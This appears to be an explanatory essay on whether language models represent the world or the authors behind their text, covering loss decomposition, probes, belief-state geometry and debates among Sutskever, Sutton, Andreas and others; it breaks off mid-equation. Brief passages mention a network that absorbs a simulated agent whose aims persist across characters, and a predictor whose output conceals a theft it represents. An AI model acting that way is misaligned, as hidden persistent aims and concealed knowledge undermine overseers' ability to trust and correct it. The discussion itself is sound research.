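# Do Language Models Model the World or the Process That Produced Their Text?

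## What a language model is trained to predict, and what stands behind the text

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It can write by drawing from those probabilities repeatedly. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most of what a model contains comes from text, much of it written by people for their own purposes. Some knew their subject, some were mistaken, some were making things up, and all left out nearly everything that was true at the time. By learning to predict this text, a model might come to represent the world that the documents describe, the people and processes that produced them, or some of each. Researchers disagree about which, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have publicly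 taken opposite sides. The answer affects how far people should trust a model's statements and whether it makes sense to say that the model has beliefs.

### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word or a fragment of one. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Training starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers. At each step the network receives a stretch of real text and outputs probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model's training text ran to more than ten trillion tokens and included software code and synthetic text,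 so not all the text a modern model learns from was written by humans.

The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For one token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token that received probability 1 costs nothing, one that received 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that received 0.01 costs 4.6 (with natural logarithms). Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write p for the distribution that the training documents come from, q for the model and n for the length of a document, and define the loss as an average over documents and positions:

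L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

They then show that the loss splits into two parts:

n · L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can reduce. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real ones, and it is zero only when the two agree. So the loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of text. The formula has no term for whether a statement is true, so a falsehood that people often write should get a higher probability than a truth that nobody writes.

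Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should make any small, easy change that would reduce a model's loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss.

Real networks fall short of a perfect match for at least two reasons. The first is a shortage of data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A false output may therefore be a bad guess by the model rather than a reflection of an author's mistake. The second reason is computational difficulty.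 Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer of that line could have picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but the model has to recover the primes from the product, which becomes infeasible as the numbers grow. More generally, a writer goes from facts and purposes to words, while a predictor has only the words so far and must infer what probably produced them.

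### The world as one cause of the text

Write w for the state of the world, a for the author and x for the text. The probability of a text is then a sum over every state of the world and every author:

P(x) = Σ P(w) P(a | w) P(x | a, w)

The first factor is the probability of a state of the world. The second is the probability that a certain kind of author is writing in that world. The third is the probability that this author, in that world, writes exactly this text. "Author" here covers the writer's knowledge and errors, aims, genre, and choices about what to include or leave out, as well as the software that later collects some pages and discards others.

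Several theorists describe versions of this picture, which differ mainly in what they put between the world and the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a process that draws an agent with beliefs and desires from a population. The agent forms an intention to communicate and expresses it in an utterance. On this account, a language model is a smoothed copy of the resulting distribution of utterances. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) replaces the individual agent with a whole society, and treats each sentence as a sample from the interpretation of experience that its members have built together. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) emphasizes the world and treats text as a lossy observation of its hidden states, with a many-to-many relation between states and sentences. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023)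 use a camera as an analogy for the whole process by which events become web pages and then filtered training data. Predicting a camera's pictures well requires a model of both the scene and the camera.

On any of these accounts, the world is one of the causes within the process that produced the text. A complete model of that process would therefore include the world, except for facts that leave no trace in any document.

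On a narrower reading, the world affects text only through what people perceive and believe. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate humans' compressed picture of the world rather than the physical world itself. In the notation above, if a includes everything the author believes and perceives, then w adds little to the third factor and matters mostly through the second, by shaping what authors believe. But w still helps explain why authors agree. Thousands of authors who have never met name the same city as a country's capital, and the fact that it is the capital is a much shorter explanation than thousands of separate opinions.

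The open question is whether the network internally represents w and a separately, or only their combined effect on the words. If it represents both, which one governs the output?

### Who names Canberra

A made-up example with numbers shows why the output alone does not settle this. Suppose that 70% of the authors who name Australia's capital are careful and write "Canberra" 98% of the time. The other 30% are careless and write it 40% of the time. With no other clue about the author, the right prediction for the text is

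0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.806

A model that outputs 0.806 has an average loss of 0.49 at that point, counting only whether the word is "Canberra" or something else. A model that outputs 0.98, as if every author were careful, has a loss of 0.78, so it predicts the text worse even though it assigns the correct answer a higher probability.

Now let the earlier part of the page suggest that its author is careless, with probability 90%. The prediction becomes

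0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.458

If the same two groups name Turkey's capital with the same success rates, and this page has already named the wrong city, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a careless author from 30% to about 93%, although nothing about Australia has changed. Tracking who is writing can therefore help a network predict the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents, and points out that inferring it can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

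But very different networks could output 0.458. One might store the fact about Australia, estimate the author's reliability, and combine the two. Another might have no entry for the capital, only a tendency to give "Canberra" a middling probability after sloppy prose. A third might classify the author as careful but have uncertain information about Australia, giving Canberra only about a 46% probability of being the capital. All three have practically the same loss on this page, but they could differ after new training. If Australia moved its government to another city and the networks were trained on a few careful news reports about it, a network with a separate entry for the capital could apply the change to sloppy pages and to questions about where the parliament sits. A network with only the tendency would have to learn each of those separately.

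### Base models and post-training

The mathematics above describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict a huge body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. It continues documents and has no settled role. Depending on the prompt, it may answer a question, add more questions in the style of an exam paper, or continue an argument from an internet forum.

Post-training consists of the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant or an agent. The network typically starts by imitating example dialogues, and preference training follows. As Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network towards responses that score well. Developers may also reward answers that an automatic check finds correct. These reward-based stages do not score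 the network by its fit to existing text, so the argument that the loss is lowest when q equals p no longer applies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters (the core of the older "simulator" view) and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Base models give cleaner evidence of what prediction by itself teaches.

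### Activations, probes and interventions

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. If the network represents the world separately from the author, that separation must appear in the activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property of a text from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or whether its writer is angry. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use that information. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

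Researchers can go further by intervening, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In one common version, they run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations, then run it on "The capital of Germany is" and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information the network uses. Millière and Buckner add a condition from the philosophy of representation, that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it.

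In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a small network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. According to Andreas, they found that the activation of a single neuron matched whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, though the network was trained without star ratings, and that fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this neuron as an example of a world model, because its definition of "world" includes the reviewers and their emotions. This usage is consistent, but it hides the distinction between modelling the world and modelling the author. If "world model" means internal states that track facts outside the text, and "author model" means states that track who is writing, the sentiment neuron belongs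 to an author model. It tracks the reviewer's attitude, and would track it just as well if the reviewer were lying about the product.

### Three things researchers might find

The most deflationary possibility is that a network has only surface statistics, a vast store of which words tend to follow which, with no separate quantity for the capital of Australia or for the writer's care. Accurate prediction does not rule this out. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. A successful probe does not rule it out by itself either, since simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography and social structure. But the training objective does not establish that a network has only surface statistics. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy"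 for the inference that a system cannot have some capacity because its operations are merely next-token predictions or linear algebra. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

A network might instead have an author model and no separate world model. It would represent that careful writers name Canberra as Australia's capital and careless ones often name another city, but not which of them is right. Andreas tested a small version of this idea with an imaginary encyclopedia in which some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author whom the text did not identify, and trained a small network to predict them. Partway through an article, a linear probe on the network's activations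 recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs. He concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have beliefs about any proposition, only to represent the beliefs of whichever authors it is imitating at the moment. The experiment shows that author models can arise without any labels. It is weaker evidence that they arise without a world model, because truth played no part in generating the articles, so the network had no world to model. Human writing is different, and Hubinger and colleagues think a pure author model is implausible for capable systems because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings.

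The remaining possibility is that a network has both a model of the world and a model of the author, and that the author model determines which facts appear in the text. Such a network would represent Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would also estimate that a particular writer is likely to get it wrong. Millière and Buckner observe that a model prompted to respond as a bird scientist tends to give correct information about birds, while the same model prompted as a conspiracy theorist may write that birds do not exist. A network with only an author model would do the same, so researchers have to look at the activations while the model writes as the conspiracy theorist. If the activations still encode the facts about birds, and editing those facts changes what the model writes in both roles, then the network represents more than the opinions of different writers.

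## Arguments about what prediction requires a model to know

Many writers have tried to settle the question by reasoning from the training task to what a network must represent if it predicts text well. They start from the same loss but reach incompatible answers, mainly because they disagree about how good the prediction has to be and how much information about the world text contains.

### Understanding the causes of the text

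Sutskever gave the best-known argument for a world model in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns to predict people could ever surpass them. In outline:

1. Text has statistical patterns because of the world and the people in it.
2. To predict text well, a network has to compress those patterns.
3. To compress them, it has to work out what causes them.

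Sutskever argued that a network that predicts well enough understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that such a network could learn from ordinary people how character and ability shape behaviour, and then extrapolate to guess what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists.

The weak point is the step from compression to causes. A network can reduce its loss a lot by learning simpler regularities, such as grammar, stock phrases and which topics go together, and Sutskever gave no estimate of how low the loss must fall before learning the causes is the only way to reduce it further. He also left unclear which causes he meant. He described what lies behind the patterns as people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and a network that captured only those would have an author model.

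In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped the system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. On one influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn by predicting their next sensations, and in doing so they acquire knowledge about things such as tigers. Alexander also cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare the count with the expected length of the line.

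So training on prediction can produce internal quantities that are nothing like a table of which word follows which. But a character count is a fact about the page, not the world or the writer. Alexander's comparison with brains also omits that light from a tiger reaches the eye directly, while a language model gets sentences that people chose to write about tigers.

### What a person would say

That difference is central to Richard Sutton's case against language models in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton defines a world model as one that predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He argues that imitating people, who do have models of the world, does not give the imitator one. A learner also needs some way to find out that it was wrong. A chatbot gets no feedback about what it should have said, and its network does not change when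 the user's answer is unexpected. Sutton concludes that without this ground truth, what pretraining provides does not even count as prior knowledge.

Patel objected that next-token prediction does involve making a prediction and then adjusting to surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, and that predicting it is not predicting how the world will respond. Patel also pointed out that a model will guess a user's reply if asked, and that models sometimes detect a mistaken approach to a maths problem and start again. Sutton accepted that the model would guess, but not that it would learn anything if the guess was wrong.

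Whether a network keeps learning after release is separate from what it already represents. A printed road map does not change when a road closes, but it is still a map of the roads. Sutton's argument about actions is stronger. Text mostly records what people did and what followed, not what would have followed if they had acted differently, and there are formal limits on what anyone can learn from such records.

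Patel conceded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that pretraining teaches a network what a human was likely to say, but he argued that a model of humans can serve as a starting point for learning about the world. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought this would have been impossible without pretraining on human text. He considered it a semantic question whether to call that starting point a world model or a model of people.

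His example shows that the starting point is useful, but it doesn't show what the starting point contains, since a good model of how mathematicians write might be enough to make it useful. The example also comes from mathematics, the one field that Sutton had set aside. Sutton thinks that mathematical consequences can be computed, while the consequences of physical actions have to be learned from experience. The question is more than semantic, because a model of people and a model of the world give different predictions wherever people are wrong.

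### Results that no author knew in advance

Two years before that interview, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed to text that blurs Sutton's distinction. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the instruments showed, and a news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have predicted the day before. The writers choose only the wording of the results or events they report.

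Suppose that researchers expect a certain kind of treatment to work in 80% of trials, but it works in 60%, and they report every result honestly. A network that copies their expectations and gives "worked" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.78 on the word that reports the result. A network that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.67, and one that could work out each result from the description of the treatment would have a loss near zero. Because honest reports match what happened, training rewards a network for predicting the results more accurately than the researchers did.

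Yudkowsky similarly argues that networks are trained to predict human errors, not to make them, and that an actress who correctly guesses which errors a person will make need not be prone to them herself. This suggests that a network could represent the right answer while writing the wrong one, though it would not always have to. For example, a child who adds 38 and 47 and forgets to carry the one will write 75. A network could predict that by finding the correct sum, 85, and then allowing for the slip. It could also add the columns without carrying and never represent 85.

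In the discussion below the essay, one reader accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that the training task is prediction to the claim that the trained network is a predictor and not a simulator. Others debate whether the lowest possible loss is much of a guide to what a limited system will reach. His defenders reply that he needs only the modest claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That claim is enough to show that learning to imitate people doesn't cap a model's ability at the human level, but it doesn't show what a particular network has learned.

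In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes considers a model asked for the output of an expensive experiment that nobody is likely to have run. The best prediction of the text may be what a person would have made up, because any report of the experiment in the training data would probably be invented.

### The agent behind the context

Andreas starts from the writer. The internet as a whole contradicts itself, but a single document mostly does not, which is why it helps a network to track who is writing. Andreas makes two claims about the models of 2022:

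- While predicting text, they sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the context, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- These representations affect what the model writes next, in the way that a person's own state of mind affects what they say.

His example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model samples "sentient" as the next word, a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would think, even though hardly anyone has written from that point of view.

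Andreas also tried a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. His prompts described Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect because the chamber contains no air. The second answer separates Pat's belief from the physics, but either a model of the world or a model of a narrator who knows physics could produce the same correction. The representations were also unreliable. Given a first sentence in which the writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, the model continued that she always made it for them when they were a child.

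### The scene and the camera

Hubinger and colleagues, who reject a pure author model, think that a capable predictor must model the scene around the writer as well as the "camera" that records it. A football reporter's next sentence, for example, depends on who scored. But they expect a network to represent a writer's immediate environment well and distant events only roughly, because each improvement in the model of the world adds less accuracy than the last.

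An example from earlier work on AI safety involves a system that predicts what a security camera will show of a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put up a screen that shows it still in place. The system should then predict that the camera will show a diamond, even if it represents the theft. Prompts have the same limitation, because a user can only give a model text, and the model has to infer what would have led to that text. For example, a page with a newspaper's name at the top may be a real article or a forgery.

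Barnes describes an error that fits this account. She gave a model the title of a blog post, without the post itself, and asked what the post said about the history of the field. The model described a discussion that was not there. She suspects this happens partly because training documents often have missing passages, for example where the text was inside an image or data processing removed it. If she is right, the answer was a reasonable prediction about a document with missing text, although it was false about the text the model was given.

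The diminishing returns that Hubinger and colleagues describe also weaken their argument. If modelling a writer's surroundings helps less and less, a network might stop at modelling what the writer believes about them. They call their picture only plausible for current models and list "a loose collection of heuristics" among the alternatives.

### A rule that runs many characters

On the simulator view, which spread among AI-safety researchers in 2022, the network is distinct from the characters it writes as. Its training text comes from people with conflicting aims, and the loss rewards matching that text, so training does not favor any one writer's aims. Proponents compare the network to the laws of physics and the characters to objects that move according to them. One student can fail an exam while another passes under the same physical laws, so the failure reflects the student rather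 than the laws. Likewise, a careless character's wrong answer does not show that the network lacks the fact.

It follows that a strong predictor can simulate characters with any aims and any level of skill up to its own. Hubinger and colleagues think this is basically right. The persona selection model and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's account of chatbots as role-players both develop this distinction between the predictor and its characters.

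Critics object that the network is not running a single simulation. A text that opens with an explosion on a bridge could come from a newspaper, a thriller or a satirical website, and the network's probabilities blend all of them. The 0.806 for Canberra was such a blend and matched neither the careful authors nor the careless ones. Andreas notes that a model does not start with any particular set of beliefs, and that each word it draws adds information about the speaker, so early in a text there may be no single speaker whose beliefs a researcher could look for. Defenders accept this, but they locate the simulation in the repeated drawing of words, which gradually narrows the range of possible speakers.

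Another criticism is that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. In pretraining, the network always continues real text, never its own. Critics imagine a predictor that is perfect except that at every step it gives a 1% probability to a symbol that never occurs in real documents, and it writes nonsense once that symbol appears. The flaw adds only 0.01 to the average loss, but after the predictor has written 1,000 tokens, the chance that the symbol has appeared is above 99.99%. Barnes expected a milder version in real models, as errors accumulated and the text looked less and less like their training data. A false statement late in a long output may come from such accumulated errors, so it is weak evidence about how the network models either the world or the people who wrote its training text.

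### Passing on what people know

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors reject the search for an agent in language models. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe the models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others have learned. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, contrast them with intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world and revise their models of it as evidence comes in. On their account, language models summarize and rearrange what such agents have written. They compare language models to market prices, which compress details of production into a number that buyers can use without understanding those details. They say that models fabricate because they have "no conception of truth and falsity", and they do not expect more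 data or computing power to turn such systems into intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The comparison with prices does not count against a world model. After a frost in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and the price carries information about the harvest even to buyers who never hear about the frost. Traditions can also carry such information. In the Patel interview, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic communities, whose members learn by imitation to prepare seal meat without poisoning themselves, though none of them could have worked out the whole procedure by reasoning. Their tradition contains facts about the world that no individual among them could explain. Like a library, a system can transmit such facts, and perhaps represent them,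 without seeking truth.

Fabrication is also poor evidence that a network has no conception of truth. Kalai and colleagues showed that a shortage of data can lead a model to produce false outputs even when every training document is true.

Eunice Yiu made a stronger claim in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that models can summarize conventional wisdom but cannot expand, evaluate or improve on it as a young child can. As a claim about current systems, this is hard to reconcile with the Olympiad results. But those models were also trained with rewards for correct answers, so their success does not show what prediction achieves by itself.

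### Where the positions make different predictions

Few of these writers propose a test, but their premises imply different outcomes. If Yudkowsky is right, a sufficiently good predictor should do better than experts at anticipating some of the events that surprised them, while Sutton's view implies that it should do no better than the experts' own guesses. Patel expects that when a network starts to learn from experience, it will learn the consequences of physical actions faster if it already has a good model of people. Sutton disagrees, because he denies that imitation provides any real knowledge to build on.

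Andreas argues that beliefs exist in a language model only for the agents it is currently modelling. If so, the model need not have an internal state that marks Canberra as Australia's capital for careful and careless writers alike. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, would expect such a shared state to exist, and to persist even when the predicted text is false.

Sutskever's argument implies that internal models of the world improve as prediction improves. Farrell and colleagues deny that scale will give a model a conception of truth, so they should expect even a very large network to represent true and false statements differently only to the extent that people tend to write them differently.

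On the simulator view, a base model's aims and opinions should change completely with the character in the prompt. Barnes thinks a network might instead absorb one of the agents it simulates, possibly by accident. Some of that agent's aims would then persist whichever character was supposed to be speaking.

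## What text alone can reveal about the world

Much of the disagreement about prediction is about how close real networks get to the lowest possible loss. One way to avoid that question is to assume a perfect predictor and work out what it would have to track. For simple sources of text the answer is exact, but it does not separate the world from the people who describe it.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

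A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among a set of states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and then starts again. An observer who knows these rules, but not where the machine is in its cycle, starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of 1/3.

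Suppose the first symbol is a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the first explanation is twice as likely. So the observer gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If a 0 then appears, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The general rule is

η′ = η T(x) / P(x | η)

This is Bayes' rule. Here η, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state, is the observer's list of probabilities for the states, T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the symbol x, and P(x | η) is the probability the observer gave to x.

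After "1, 0" the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it was at the start. But if a 1 comes next, an observer who has seen "1, 0" knows that the random digit follows and gives 0 a probability of 1/2, while an observer who has just begun gives it 2/3. A network that learns only to predict the next symbol can therefore predict later symbols better if it distinguishes histories that give the same probabilities for the next one.

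Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from such machines. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. A linear regression from the network's 64 activations to the correct belief states reproduced that fractal. The pattern sharpened during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

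A second machine had 36 possible belief states, many with identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). So the network kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next symbol, although the researchers found them only by combining activations from all its layers.

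Keenan Pepper later found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. But it is not the only possible solution, because Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the second machine perfectly without this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks use the belief states for Bayesian updating. Their machines were also small, with three to five states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, a full list of probabilities would need more numbers than a network has activations, so a network could hold only a compressed version.

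### Whose states they are

The hidden states are states of the whole generator. In the example of Australia's capital, a state would combine a fact (which city is the capital) with a type of author (careful or careless), and a belief state would give a probability to each combination. The theory doesn't label any direction in the space of belief states as representing the world or the author. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the different users in training data as separate components of the generator, so that a model must infer both who is writing and how far along their text is.

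Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce text with exactly the same statistics. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn a minimal one, with no more states than it needs to predict the text. If two situations differ in the world but lead to the same documents, a minimal predictor does not need to distinguish them. Theorems showing that capable agents must contain world models apply to systems that act to reach goals, so they do not show that a system that only predicts must distinguish such situations.

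### Honest authors and inverted ones

Imagine a world, w, in which every author is honest. Now imagine the opposite world, in which every basic fact is reversed and every author reverses each basic fact again before writing about it. The two worlds produce identical libraries:

P(x | w, honest authors) = P(x | opposite of w, inverting authors)

Because this holds for every text x, reading cannot change the odds between the two explanations. Someone who initially thinks honest authors are 99 times as likely will still think so after ten trillion tokens. The two explanations also give the same loss. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* makes a similar point about text in general, that more data may not settle which state of the world underlies it without some other reason to prefer one.

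We dismiss the inverting authors because of assumptions about people, for example that they usually write to inform and that they learn about their surroundings by looking. A network could have a built-in bias toward the simpler explanation, but that would be an assumption too.

The problem is harder to dismiss when only some authors invert the truth. If 70% of authors are honest and 30% say the opposite of what is true, the text is the same as in a world where the facts are reversed, 30% are honest, and 70% say the opposite. A reader can discover that there are two camps and which authors belong to each, but needs a reason from outside the text to think that the larger camp is the honest one.

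### Three sources

Assumptions about authors also determine how much their agreement is worth. Suppose that three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, answer a yes-or-no question with yes, yes and no, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability of these reports is

- 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the true answer is yes
- 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the true answer is no

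The probability of yes is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.70. If the second source copied the first, its report adds nothing, so the calculation becomes 0.7 × 0.3 against 0.3 × 0.7 and the probability stays at 0.50. If all three sources are independent but each is right only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.30.

A predictor could learn from text that some sources copy others. Over many yes-or-no questions, two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them, while a source and its copy always agree. But two independent sources that are each right 30% of the time also agree on 58%. Agreement rates therefore help a predictor work out which sources depend on which others, but not whether the sources are usually right, and consistent errors across many sources can look just like independent discoveries of a fact.

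### The octopus

In the inverted world, readers who knew the custom would reverse each statement, and we would naturally say that their sentences meant the opposite of ours. This raises the question of how anyone could learn what words mean from text alone. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that nobody could. It defines form as the observable marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between forms and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Since those intents concern something outside language, the paper concludes that no amount of form would be enough for a system to learn meaning.

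Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can offer only "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similarly worded messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller argue that people always have new things to communicate, so a system that only matches forms to forms will eventually fail.

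They also warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, because speakers can lie or be mistaken. So by their definition, the octopus lacks both a world model and an author model, because it doesn't know what coconuts are or what B was trying to say about them.

Bender and Koller argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but GPT-3 soon got their arithmetic questions right. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, replies on their behalf that the scenarios illustrate what is missing from the training data and were never a test. But he also argues that the octopus in their thought experiment only has to produce messages, and that it is not obvious why it could not, in principle, learn exactly how B, the person it impersonates, would reply. On this reading, their thesis is only that some sufficiently long or clever conversation would expose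 the octopus, which Michael thinks has few practical consequences. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, likewise found no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, and no guarantee that they would.

A different reply comes from the philosophy of reference. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano and reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is wrong. His word refers to Peano because its history runs back through other speakers to the man himself. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that the words in a model's training text have such histories too, which may be enough for the model's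 own words to refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way this requires. They ask only whether the link between words and things exists, not whether a model can learn it, which is Bender and Koller's question. Even if the link exists, a model could refer to a thing and know almost nothing about it, as Luke does with Peano.

### Assertions

Bender and Koller considered the objection that a learner could get meaning from the tests in computer code, an argument that later work made precise. A test might be a line asserting that x equals 3 just after another line has set x to 3. Programmers write assertions they expect to hold, so the text contains evidence of what the code does. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might pick up meaning this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret the tests.

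*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary learner that can ask, as many times as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is more help than any text would give. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can always find a way to represent expressions with the same value identically. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first with the same value, and uses that string's place in the order as the meaning. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number. These numbers show which expressions are equivalent, but not what any of them is about.

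The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programs that check whether a number n is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. A learner that has tried every n up to 1,000 and always got "true" cannot tell a limit of 1,001 from an infinite one. Trying more numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the limit could always be higher than the largest number tried.

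The proof requires the learner to be right about every possible n. If n has a known maximum, a short search finds whatever part of the limit matters. Someone who could run the programs but not look up the limit also could not settle the question after finitely many runs. The obstacle is therefore finite evidence and has little to do with text. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be at least as hard as code, but they do not prove it.

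### What follows from what

Text can reveal more if we make a stronger assumption about its authors. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) start with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when they are as likely to say y after x as to repeat x.

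Take three equally common kinds of speaker, with no cats, one cat and two cats, and three sentences: "I have no cats", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". People with two cats choose evenly between the last two sentences, and the others have only one true sentence to say. The probabilities of some two-sentence texts are then:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 1/12 |
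| I have two cats | I have a cat | 1/12 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 5/12 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 1/12 |

The first two rows match, so having two cats entails having a cat, but the last two differ, so having a cat does not entail having two. The calculation uses only the frequencies of texts and the assumption about how speakers choose what to say.

Real people do not pick true sentences at random. The main theorem is about "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who prefer sentences that are short and tell the listener something new. For them, x entails y exactly when

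p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

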